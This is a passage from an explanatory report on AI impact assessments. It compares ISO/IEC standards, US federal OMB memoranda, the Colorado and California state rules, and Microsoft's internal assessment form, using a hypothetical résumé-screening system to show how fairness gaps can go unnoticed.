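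Finally, the organisation decides who approves an assessment, when it needs outside validation, and how to monitor and review the results. CMS writes that organisations "must" take many of these steps, but the draft uses "should", and the published standard describes itself as guidance.

This gives the organisation a lot of discretion. The draft lists the organisation's appetite for risk and the competitive landscape among the factors that can shape the process, so a retailer could justify a lighter process by pointing out that its rivals do no more.

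### What to write down

The second half covers the content of the assessment. The table follows the clauses in Standards Australia's *Information technology* (2025), the Australian edition, and applies them to the résumé software.

| Subject | What the retailer might write |
|---|---|
| The system and its purpose | Scores 10,000 applications a year so that recruiters read 2,000 |
| Intended and unintended uses | Built for a first sorting of applicants, not for setting salaries |
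| Data | Records of past hires, with few people who took career breaks |
| Algorithms and models | Who built the model, and how the vendor tested it |
| Deployment environment | Applications in English, some from people who learned it as adults |
| Interested parties | Applicants directly; recruiters and current staff as well |
| Benefits and harms | Faster replies, but more rejections of qualified people with career breaks |
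| Failures and foreseeable misuse | The software misreads an unusual layout; recruiters treat a high score as proof of ability |
| Measures | Recruiters read 100 rejected résumés a month |

The row on misuse is useful because it covers predictable human behaviour as well as software faults. Under the draft's definition, misuse is reasonably foreseeable if it can result from readily predictable behaviour by the system's intended users. The vendor may never have meant the score to replace a recruiter's judgement, but a busy recruiter could easily use it that way, so the retailer should plan for this.

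The clause on benefits and harms has eight subject headings: accountability, transparency, fairness and discrimination, privacy, reliability, safety, explainability, and environmental impact. Most of these are qualities of a system. Neither human rights nor loss of income has its own heading, although the guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 lists both human rights and financial consequences. An assessor who used the headings as a checklist could describe an unexplained rejection in detail without considering how it affected the applicant.

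The marked-up draft also shows that the heading "actual and potential impacts" became "actual and reasonably foreseeable impacts" late in the drafting, the same limit that Congress added to US environmental impact statements in 2023. Under this limit, assessors do not have to speculate about remote possibilities, but they also have a reason to leave out harms they did not look hard enough to foresee.

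The standard's annexes provide a template, a classification of harms and benefits, and guidance on combining the assessment with others, such as privacy or human rights assessments. This guidance could help with the duplication that irritated participants in the Dutch trials.

### The certifiable standard

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and procedures with which an organisation controls its use of AI. It contains 38 controls under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). An organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the omission, but it must still assess impacts to conform, because the standard's mandatory main text also requires this.

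The wording is available in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an identical Indian edition. The organisation must:

- define a process for assessing what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and societies;
- examine each system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse in its technical and social setting;
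- carry out assessments at planned intervals or when it proposes significant changes;
- keep the results, and consider them in its risk assessment.

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* describes this duty as applying to systems with a high potential impact. The clause has no such limit, but the accompanying guidance lets the organisation specify the circumstances that call for an assessment, so many firms may assess only their riskier systems.

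The organisation also defines who the interested parties are, and can make the results available to them "where appropriate". The retailer could show its assessment to corporate customers and withhold it from job applicants.

A certified organisation doesn't have to use 42005. It could meet the requirement with NIST's guidance or its own template, as long as the process satisfies 42001.

### Risk to the organisation and impact on people

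A third standard, ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), describes the purpose of risk management as creating and protecting value. It treats a risk as something that could move an organisation away from its objectives, for better or worse. An impact assessment under 42005 starts from the people affected, so the same events can rank very differently under the two approaches, as the retailer's software shows.

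| Event | Risk to the retailer | Impact on applicants |
|---|---|---|
| The software passes 40% of qualified people with career breaks and 60% of other qualified people | Low: recruiters still have 1,680 qualified applicants | High: 120 more people lose their chance than if the rates were equal |
| The software breaks down for two days | Moderate: overtime and late hiring | Low: replies arrive two days later |
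| A newspaper reports the gap in pass rates | High: lawsuits and lost customers | None beyond the harm already done |

If the retailer has 200 jobs to fill, it has more than eight qualified applicants for each and may never notice the ones it missed. A manager who looked only at the middle column would spend money on preventing breakdowns. The manager could also reduce the third risk by keeping the test results secret, but that would not help the applicants.

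The standards do connect the two. ISO/IEC 23894 advises organisations to consult a range of groups inside and outside the organisation, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires risk assessments to cover consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the organisation. The retailer can also make fairness one of its objectives, which makes the gap in pass rates a risk to that objective. But the retailer decides how much risk is acceptable, as it does under NIST's framework, so its management may accept the 120 lost chances.

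The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by the European Commission's science service, finds that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations using AI. It calls for European standards to focus on health, safety and fundamental rights instead. The draft European standard described in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* has this focus. It requires developers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

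### What a certificate proves

To certify the retailer under 42001, an auditor would check, among other things, that it has a process for assessing impacts, follows that process and keeps the results. If the file records the 20-point gap in pass rates and a manager's signature accepting it, the retailer's paperwork could be in order even while the software keeps rejecting people with career breaks. BSI warns in its edition of 42005 that complying with a standard gives no immunity from legal obligations.

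Bureau Veritas, a certification company, says it has certified Dubai Police under ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate covers how the force manages AI, not whether any particular police system is accurate or fair, or whether the police should use it.

The certificate doesn't establish compliance with the EU AI Act either, as *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the goals and definitions of 42001 don't match those of the quality management system the Act requires, so the Commission has requested a separate European standard. Under EU law, a system that meets certain European standards is presumed to conform to the rules, so the authorities have to prove that it doesn't. The Joint Research Centre notes that documents containing only guidance cannot provide this presumption, which rules out 42005. The Commission has requested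 standards on ten subjects, but the fundamental rights assessment that some deployers must carry out is not among them.

Certification still adds a check that NIST's framework lacks, because an outsider looks at the organisation's records and can refuse the certificate. A company whose customers demand a certificate has a strong reason to keep those records properly. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), sets rules for the certifiers. But the certifier is a weak accountability forum, because it mainly judges how the organisation manages AI, and applicants have no part in the exchange.

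### Who writes the standard and who can read it

Experts draft ISO standards through their national standards bodies, and other organisations can take part in liaison with ISO and IEC, but individuals such as job applicants have no direct role. Large companies can pay a team to attend meetings for years, while civil society groups often struggle to find the time and money. The European Commission's request for European AI standards calls for measures to help small companies and representatives of society participate, which suggests that they would otherwise be poorly represented.

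The price of 181 francs is another obstacle. A company can easily afford it, but an applicant who wants to know whether an employer followed the standard may be less willing to pay. The copyright notice also forbids posting the text for others without permission. Commenting on a draft can cost money too. The 2024 draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), was on sale from €74.40. When the Bureau of Indian Standards (2025) consulted on adopting an ISO document about bias in AI, it left out the technical content and referred readers to the ISO/IEC original or to its own staff.

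An impact assessment is partly supposed to persuade the people affected that an organisation has considered their interests, and they can't judge that well if they have to buy the guidance first. ISO could argue that sales help pay for the work and that professionals will buy what they need, but this is more reasonable for a standard on screw threads, whose readers are mostly manufacturers, than for one on impact assessments.

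### Shared vocabulary and early uptake

The best argument for ISO/IEC 42005, as for NIST's framework, is the shared vocabulary. A vendor in one country and a retailer in another can agree on what "foreseeable misuse" means, and the vendor can prepare one set of documents for many customers. The retailer can see which sections are missing, and an auditor can compare the assessment with the organisation's written procedure. These benefits don't depend on a legal duty, but the contract would still need to set its own limit on the gap in pass rates.

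So far, there is little evidence that organizations use ISO/IEC 42005. Standards bodies in Britain, Australia and the United States (ANSI's *Information technology*, 2025) adopted it as a national standard within months of its publication, but that does not show that anyone uses it. *Impact Matters! An Audit Method to Evaluate AI Projects and their Impact* (2026) cites the standard's list of topics as important for a new method of examining AI projects, so at least some researchers find it useful.

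Certifications under 42001 are announced individually, mostly by certifiers with a commercial interest. BSI, which publishes the British edition of 42005, has certified the Saudi standards body under 42001. There is no good overall count. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives certificate numbers for 16 management standards, including almost 1.5 million for quality management and about 97,000 for information security, but not for 42001.

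## Impact assessments required by United States governments

Most US federal agencies must complete an AI impact assessment before they deploy a system that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies run, set this requirement, which is binding, unlike NIST's framework. No federal law imposes a similar general requirement on private companies. Colorado passed a law that did so in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. California's privacy rules require companies to assess some automated decisions.

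OMB issued its first memorandum on the subject, M-24-10, in March 2024, under President Biden. On 3 April 2025 it replaced this with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Laws passed in 2020 and 2022 require OMB to give agencies such guidance, so a new president can rewrite it but would need Congress to abolish it.

### Which federal systems count as high-impact

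AI is "high-impact" under M-25-21 if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, privacy, health, safety, infrastructure, and access to housing, credit, jobs and critical government services. A system can be high-impact even if an official makes the final decision.

The memorandum also lists 15 categories of use that federal agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include medical diagnosis, facial recognition by police, risk assessments of visa applicants, the hiring of federal staff and the detection of fraud against government services.

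An official can still decide that a listed system doesn't meet the definition, and the words "principal basis" are open to interpretation. A US agency could argue that a system isn't covered because its investigators rely mainly on the claimant's file and treat the score as a hint. Canada's directive covers software that merely assists an official. Software that consists only of rules written by staff is exempt from the US requirements, as are national security systems. The intelligence agencies don't have to follow the risk management rules.

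### Seven items and a signature

At a minimum, the assessment must cover:

- the purpose of the AI and its expected benefit, compared with the agency's existing process;
- the quality of the data and its suitability for the task, including any information about legally protected groups;
- the potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and plans to reduce the harm;
- a schedule for reassessment;
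- the costs and any expected savings;
- the findings of an independent reviewer;
- the signature of the person who accepts the risk.

The reviewer works for the same agency but must not have helped develop the system. The reviewer's comments stay on file and go to the official who signs. That official may sign despite an objection.

Agencies must let officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level", and OMB encourages them to choose someone accountable for the results the system is supposed to deliver. For the fraud software, that could be the manager whose job is to reduce fraud. This manager probably understands the programme better than anyone higher up, but also has the most to gain from approving the software. Canada, by contrast, requires more senior approval as the impact level rises.

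Agencies must also test the system before deployment, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals and take public feedback, though some of these requirements apply only when "appropriate". If a high-impact system doesn't meet these minimum practices, the agency must safely stop using it.

### Waivers and pilots

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system. The officer must state in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer reports the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertifies it every year. The National Archives says it will grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

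The chief AI officer is an awkward choice to decide whether to lift a safeguard, because the officer is also supposed to promote AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the memorandum describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates".

Pilots are exempt without a waiver if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt in or out "when possible". The memorandum doesn't specify how large or long a pilot may be. In Canada, a pilot is covered as soon as its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients.

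Agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, summaries of their waivers, and summaries of their decisions that a listed system is not high-impact, but they don't have to publish the assessments. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so it gives no one grounds to sue over a missing assessment. Agencies account for their compliance to OMB, which answers to the same president as most of the agencies it supervises.

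### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) find the continuity between the Biden memorandum and the later one more striking than the changes. The definition of AI, the inventories, the chief AI officers and the duty to stop using non-compliant systems all remain. Friedler contributed to the Biden memorandum, so this is not a neutral view, but a comparison of the two texts supports it.

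The changes affect what an assessment can achieve. The table compares M-25-21 with M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The 2024 duties concerning demographic groups, consultation, notice and opt-outs applied only to AI that affected people's rights.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | Agencies should not use AI whose benefits don't meaningfully outweigh its risks | An official accepts the risk |
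| Demographic groups | Test for significant differences in performance | Describe data on protected groups and potential effects on civil rights |
| Consultation | Consult affected communities | Let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate |
| Notice | Tell people when AI leads to a decision against them | No equivalent |
| Opting out | Offer a human alternative, where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
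| Exempting a listed system | Chief AI officer decides after a risk assessment and reports to OMB within 30 days | An "appropriate agency official" decides in writing; OMB can ask to see the decision |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified |

The first row is probably the most important. Under the old text, an agency that found more harm than benefit was supposed to stop using the system. Under M-25-21, agencies must still stop if they can't properly reduce the risks, but the official who signs decides how much remaining risk is acceptable, much as under NIST's framework.

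The loss of notice matters most to a family whose payment stops because of a fraud score. M-24-10 exempted fraud detection from its opt-out requirement, but the agency would still have had to tell the family that AI contributed to the decision.

Friedler and Selbst see a shift away from individual rights and from concern about discrimination, but they warn against assuming that every cut had a motive. The new memorandum has about 9,700 words, down from 14,700, and some of the deleted text repeated other passages. In March 2025, a coalition led by the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, had urged the administration to keep the safeguards. The memorandum kept most of the general practices but dropped several of those aimed at discrimination.

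### What agencies had done by April 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place. Later that month, OMB published an inventory of 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, about twice as many uses as the year before (GovExec, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026).

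*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), from the small data site AI Analytics, counts 445 high-impact uses. It also counts 110 that agencies had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not, about one for every four accepted as high-impact. Many of these exemptions may be sound, since the categories are broad, but each one removes the duty to carry out an assessment.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* gives the best account of compliance. Its reporters contacted 28 agencies and read their updated inventories. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not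 comply.

NASA said its one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete. The State Department's inventory gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The Department of Energy reclassified two Copilot assistants at a national laboratory as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same for a records system.

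FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The one it describes excused a document search tool at Los Alamos from independent review, although the Department of Energy didn't class the tool as high-impact. Agencies may have rarely needed waivers, because reclassifying a system removes all the duties and requires less paperwork.

The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had posted no updated inventories and did not reply to FedScoop. Some parts of the Justice Department had earlier said their assessments were still in progress, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. Homeland Security uses some of the most intrusive systems, including Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and identify them by biometric matching. The department had been partly shut down for more than 50 days over a budget dispute,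 but it had known about the deadline for a year. FedScoop described the app as still in use, so the rule that agencies must stop using non-compliant systems had no visible effect on it.

A completed inventory does not prove that an agency assessed its AI well. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in February 2026 that Homeland Security's inventory contained the required information. But the entries give little detail about how well the department's immigration enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). In October, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* recommended clearer roles and better staffing for the Defense Department's responsible AI programme, which is a separate policy. No outside auditor appears to have examined the quality of the assessments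 under M-25-21.

### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

Members of Congress introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2025. It would place a similar duty on companies, but it has never become law.

*Obligations to assess* (Oduro, Moss and Metcalf, 2022) analyses the 2022 version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The bill would apply to companies that use automated systems in critical decisions about, for example, education, employment, health care, housing, finance and legal services. A company would assess its own system. It would also consult its staff and outsiders, including advocates for the groups affected, unless consulting them was prohibitively difficult.

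The company would keep the full assessment and send a summary to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection regulator. The FTC would publish part of each summary in a searchable repository, along with a yearly report on trends. The 2019 version left publication up to the companies. Under the newer design, a job applicant could find out that the retailer assesses its résumé software, but could not read the whole assessment.

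Oduro and colleagues observe that this bill and similar ones rely heavily on disparate impact, the American legal counterpart of the indirect discrimination in the Dutch example. The usual test is the four-fifths rule, under which a practice is suspect if a disadvantaged group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the advantaged group's.

The retailer's software shows how this test can miss a problem. It passed 40 per cent of qualified applicants with career breaks and 60 per cent of the others, so the first rate was 67 per cent of the second. But anti-discrimination law protects people by sex, not by career break. Suppose half of the 3,000 qualified applicants are women, as are 480 of the 600 with career breaks.

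| Qualified applicants | No career break | Career break | Résumé reaches a recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 women | 1,020 | 480 | 804 (53.6%) |
| 1,500 men | 1,380 | 120 | 876 (58.4%) |

The women's rate is 92 per cent of the men's, so the software comfortably passes the test, even though women make up four-fifths of the people it treats worst. The retailer would find the gap only if someone thought to compare applicants by career break. Oduro and colleagues warn of this kind of problem, in which a group must be recognised as a group before it can get justice.

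Some of the bill's provisions went into the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 privacy bill with wider support, but Congress didn't pass that either.

### Colorado's repealed duty

Colorado came closest to requiring companies to carry out AI impact assessments. Its AI Act of May 2024 would have required companies that used high-risk AI in areas such as hiring, lending and housing to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, run a risk management programme, assess impacts every year and publish a summary. The assessment was also part of a safe harbour that would have helped companies defend themselves against action by the state attorney general.

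Criticism began as soon as the governor signed the law. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* describes two failed attempts at reform, after which legislators postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn the law, arguing that designing and training a model is expression under the First Amendment. The US Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later, according to Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*. The attorney general then said he would not enforce the original law while the state prepared a new one.

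On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed SB26-189, which replaces Colorado's 2024 AI act. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law drops the duty to carry out impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). No company ever had to complete one under the 2024 act.

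The new law gives rights to individuals instead. It applies when automated technology materially influences an important decision about someone. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists rights to disclosure, explanation and correction, and to request human review. Companies must also keep records for three years. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

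A rejected applicant may well prefer these rights to an assessment in the retailer's files. If an explanation shows that the software misread a date, a recruiter can correct the result. But the new law does not require the retailer to look for patterns across applicants, such as worse treatment of people with career breaks.

Colorado's older privacy law still requires a data protection assessment when a company's processing creates a "heightened risk of harm" to consumers. According to EPIC's comparison of assessment laws, *Assessing the Assessments* (2023), the law also requires testing for bias, which most other state privacy laws do not. But the law doesn't count job applicants as consumers, so it would not cover the résumé software.

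### California's risk assessments

California's rules cover job applicants. The state's privacy agency wrote them under the California Consumer Privacy Act, which applies to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data. The state approved the rules in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026.

A company must carry out a risk assessment before it processes personal information in ways that present a significant risk to privacy. Such processing includes selling personal information and using automated decision-making technology for a "significant decision", which is one about finance, housing, education, employment or health care. The technology counts only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The retailer's software probably counts, because recruiters reject 8,000 applications a year without reading them. It would not count if a recruiter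 with the authority to overrule it properly reviewed every application.

In the assessment, the company describes:

- its purpose, the personal information it uses and how many people this affects;
- the logic of the technology and how it will use the output;
- the benefits, the harm to people's privacy, which can include unlawful discrimination, and the safeguards;
- whether it will go ahead, and who approved the assessment.

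California's stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits. California keeps this test, which OMB dropped, but each company applies it to its own processing.

A company must do the assessment before it starts the processing, but one that was already using the technology before 2026 has until 31 December 2027. Companies must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change.

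The first filings are due on 1 April 2028 and cover 2026 and 2027, with yearly filings after that. In each filing, a senior manager tells the privacy agency how many assessments the company did and what kinds of personal information they involved, and attests under penalty of perjury that the company did them. The filing doesn't include the assessments, but the agency or the attorney general can demand one, and the company has 30 days to produce it. The rules give the public no right to see the filings or the assessments.

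The agency will therefore receive much less information than the FTC would under the federal bill. A filing could show that the retailer completed four assessments without revealing that one of them found a 20-point gap. The agency would have to ask for that assessment, and it would need some reason to suspect a problem.

### Federal pressure on state laws

The Trump administration wants to stop states from regulating AI separately. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. Forty state attorneys general, including Colorado's, opposed it, but Colorado Governor Jared Polis supported it, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* points out. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

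An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the pressure seems to have had some effect in Colorado. Goodwin lists the federal campaign among the concerns that led the state to set up the committee behind the new law. It isn't possible to say how much this mattered, because the governor and local businesses had been demanding changes since 2024.

California's rules remain in force, and xAI's argument may be harder to use against them because they govern the use of personal data, not the design of models. A different First Amendment argument could be a greater threat. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful content, holding that it probably compelled companies to express opinions. California could answer that a privacy risk assessment concerns how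 a company handles data, not the content it publishes. If courts rejected that distinction, almost any compulsory impact assessment for companies would be at risk. A federal statute that overrode state AI laws could also displace California's rules if it covered privacy law.

None of this affects M-25-21, which governs only the federal government's own use of AI.

### Cost, disclosure and self-assessment

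Businesses object that assessments are expensive and slow. Proskauer, a law firm that advises employers, describes the original Colorado law as a potentially "significant compliance undertaking on an aggressive timeline". Legislators also heard complaints that the duties would stifle innovation. Assessments do cost money, especially for a company that buys its software and has to get the information from a vendor. But the retailer's test in the NIST example consisted of going through a year of applications, which is a modest expense for a company that fills 200 office jobs a year, though it would be a much heavier burden for a firm that hires five people.

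Companies also worry about disclosure because a detailed assessment may reveal trade secrets, and a frank account of known risks is useful evidence for anyone who sues them. Most state laws address this by keeping the assessments confidential. EPIC's comparison covers seven state privacy laws that require assessments, including Virginia's and Indiana's, and none makes them public. Under six of them, only the attorney general can see the assessments, which are exempt from freedom of information requests.

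EPIC considers publication and independent testing marks of an effective assessment. Among the 11 state laws and proposals it compared, only a Washington bill provided for third-party testing, and only the Washington and Massachusetts proposals required publication. EPIC also objects that Colorado's new law doesn't let residents sue companies themselves. If a company writes its own assessment, keeps it private and can't be sued by the people affected, enforcement depends on an attorney general with enough staff and interest to request the assessment.

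Confidentiality may make employees more candid, but that only helps if somebody with power over the company reads the assessment. Publishing a summary would address much of the objection about trade secrets, because the retailer could report its pass rates for different groups without revealing how the software calculates a score. The objection about lawsuits would remain, because a rejected applicant's lawyer would want those pass rates.

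## How companies assess their own systems

Some companies assess their AI systems even where no law requires it. Microsoft's product teams do so under an internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, which dates from 2019. NIST's reading list includes the assessment form that Microsoft (2022) published. Under the 2022 version of the Standard, Microsoft told teams to complete the form early, typically while still deciding what the product should do, and to get every required approval before development started.

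### A hospital system on Microsoft's form

Microsoft's guide to the form (2022) works through the example of a hypothetical system that predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital. Staff use the predictions to allocate beds, and administrators use them to schedule nurses.

The team first lists every use it can think of, however outlandish, and sorts the list into intended uses, unsupported uses and misuses. Intended uses, such as allocating beds and scheduling nurses, are those the team designs and tests for. Unsupported uses are those the team can foresee but has not tested for, such as an insurer refusing to pay for days beyond the predicted stay. Misuse would include hospital staff hacking the system to change nurses' shifts. The team then fills in five sections.

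| Section | What the team writes | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| System information | What it is building and why, release dates, places, languages and intended uses | Beds for surgery patients, shifts for nurses |
| Intended uses | For each use: fitness for purpose, people affected, benefits, harms and the role of humans | Patients can arrange childcare, but a wrong prediction could cut their recovery short |
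| Adverse impact | Unsupported and restricted uses, limitations, failures, misuse and sensitive uses | An insurer refuses to pay for a longer stay |
| Data requirements | What data the system needs, and whether existing data is suitable | A model trained in British hospitals needs retraining for use elsewhere |
| Summary of impact | A first idea for reducing each harm, and the sign-off | Compare predictions for low-income patients with those for others |

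To show that a system is fit for purpose, the team explains why it would solve the problem better than other approaches and gives its evidence. For instance, software that detects smiles is a poor way to measure emotion, because people can smile without being happy. Microsoft accepts experiments, surveys and conversations with experts as evidence. It also accepts marketing reports, which are better evidence that customers want a product than that it works.

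The team then looks for people the system could affect, using prompts that range from operators and patients to bystanders and hackers. In the example, the team lists emergency patients separately from scheduled ones, because the model may predict their stays less accurately. It leaves out former patients, whose anonymised records trained the model, reasoning that the system can no longer affect them. A team can do all this by brainstorming on its own. Microsoft encourages research with the people affected, but a team can finish the form without it, whereas the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted developers to face a panel of patients.

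### From a harm to a safeguard

In the last section, the team matches each harm against the Standard's 17 goals, nine of which apply to every AI system. Each goal's requirements serve as the safeguard. If no goal fits, the team has to devise its own safeguard.

In the hospital example, the system could harm low-income patients, who may have gone home early in the past because they could not afford to stay. The model could learn from this to predict short stays for these patients, who would then get a bed for too little time. The team plans to compare the system's performance for low-income and other patients, and to reconsider the design if it finds a disparity.

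Whether a team finds a disparity can depend on what it compares. Suppose low-income patients needed five days in hospital but usually left after three. A model that predicted three days would match the hospital's records, so a team that compared only error rates would find nothing wrong. To find the problem, it would have to compare the predicted stays of patients with the same medical needs. Microsoft's wording allows either test, and the form sets no limit on how large a disparity may remain.

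### Sensitive uses and sign-off

A team must report its system to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI if any use or misuse could:

- affect someone's legal position or access to things such as credit, education, a job, health care, housing or welfare benefits;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict or undermine someone's human rights.

These triggers are broad. The hospital team concludes that all the uses on its list are sensitive, including scheduling nurses' shifts. A résumé software vendor would also have to report its product, even if recruiters read every application, because the software could affect who gets a job. The US government's "principal basis" test for its own agencies is narrower.

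The office's Sensitive Uses team then advises the product team on reducing the harm, and the product team has to follow that advice. The office also keeps a list of restricted uses, which have their own conditions.

For other systems, the review can be much lighter. The team names its reviewers on the first page of the form, following its division's compliance process. At a minimum, the manager in charge of the product checks that the form is complete. Reviewers confirm that people with different expertise worked on the form, and they can add comments, but the sign-off has no question about whether the remaining harm is acceptable. The team must update the form at least once a year, when it adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

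### How the process works in 2026

Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and software sends them the requirements for that product's level of risk. As in Canada, the answers determine how much work follows, but Microsoft does not publish the questions or the rules for setting the level. The new Standard also has a chapter on AI that Microsoft uses but did not build. Microsoft's account of the new Standard does not mention the 2022 form, so it is unclear how much of the form survives.

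The report gives these figures for July 2025 to June 2026:

- **Sensitive uses:** the team received more than 450 cases, about a quarter of the 1,900 or so it has processed since 2019. Over 30 per cent involved AI agents or similar systems that act with some autonomy.
- **Custom systems:** nearly 30 per cent of those cases, or about 135, were systems built for particular customers. That would include about 28 in health care and life sciences and 14 in finance.
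- **Generative AI:** nearly 2,500 products and features went through the process before release. Microsoft calls these cases "reviews" in one place and submissions for guidance in another, and a request for guidance could involve much less scrutiny than a review.

These are measures of workload. Microsoft does not say alongside them how many products its reviewers stopped, delayed or changed.

The report's case studies are more informative. The developers of Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars, made it ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. It also refuses to rate individual employees. More than 250 clinicians helped test Copilot Health, a service that answers medical questions. Its developers designed it to ask follow-up questions because someone with calf pain, for example, may not think to mention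 a recent long-haul flight. An image generator's developers tightened a filter to reduce pictures of children in worrying situations, and accepted that it would also block some harmless requests.

The last example shows a team giving up some usefulness for safety. But Microsoft chose the cases, and all three products reached users, so a reader cannot tell from them what would make the reviewers reject a product.

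### Selbst's argument for imperfect assessments

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Andrew Selbst, a legal scholar who had earlier proposed impact statements for predictive policing, examines what would happen if the law required companies to assess their algorithms. He points out that developers know which data they chose, what they tested and what they decided against, while the public and regulators mostly do not. Regulators therefore can't write precise rules for every system. They have to ask open questions and rely on companies to cooperate in answering them.

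Companies also want to make money and avoid lawsuits, and Selbst expects these aims to shape how they carry out an open-ended duty. A vendor told to assess "unfair effects" might take this to mean effects a court could punish. It would then test its résumé software for differences by sex and race and find little. The assessment would be accurate and would satisfy the legal department, even though the vendor never compared applicants with and without career breaks.

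Hiring outside assessors may not solve this. Selbst argues that they would depend on the companies for their income and would benefit from a reputation for being friendly to clients.

Even so, Selbst favours assessments because they can make developers think about harm while a design is still easy to change, and because they leave a record of what developers decided and why. Selbst thinks the first benefit will be hard to achieve in the short term, because it depends on companies taking the exercise seriously. The second does not require full compliance. If fifty vendors described how they tested their résumé software, a regulator could learn which tests were common and which nobody ran, even if most of the vendors were complacent about the results. Lawmakers could then write more specific rules.

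Selbst also expects attitudes to change, so that companies need less policing as assessments become a normal part of the job. To encourage this, regulators should learn how developers work and ask for information at points where a project naturally pauses.

The case for documentation is weaker if companies all leave out the same things. A regulator can learn from fifty incomplete records if the gaps differ, but will get a consistent but false picture of the industry if every legal department removes whatever might help a plaintiff.

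### Whether companies reflect early

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024) describe in detail assessments at a large audio-streaming platform. They carried out 107 assessments with teams that build recommendation, personalisation and subscription systems, and held eight interviews about the process. The teams answered more than two dozen questions, including whether they had measured unequal outcomes for listeners or for music and podcast creators, and what they had changed as a result.

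The difficulties fell into three groups. Teams did not know how to measure fairness or adequate representation. They had to deal with ageing infrastructure and with responsibilities spread across a large organisation. They also needed staff, and guidance on which problems to tackle first.

The shortage of staff and the competing priorities fit Selbst's prediction, since product teams have to balance reflection against their other work. Measurement is a different problem, because a team that sincerely wants to treat musicians fairly may still not know whether to compare how often the software recommends them, how many listeners they gain or how much they earn. A weak answer on the form therefore does not always indicate self-interest, and better methods might improve some answers more than stricter enforcement would.

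The platform used these assessments to find systems that needed closer examination, not to audit each model's code or output. The study covers only one company, where the typical harm is milder than losing a job or a home. Ashar and colleagues leave to future work the question of how to involve people who may have been harmed.

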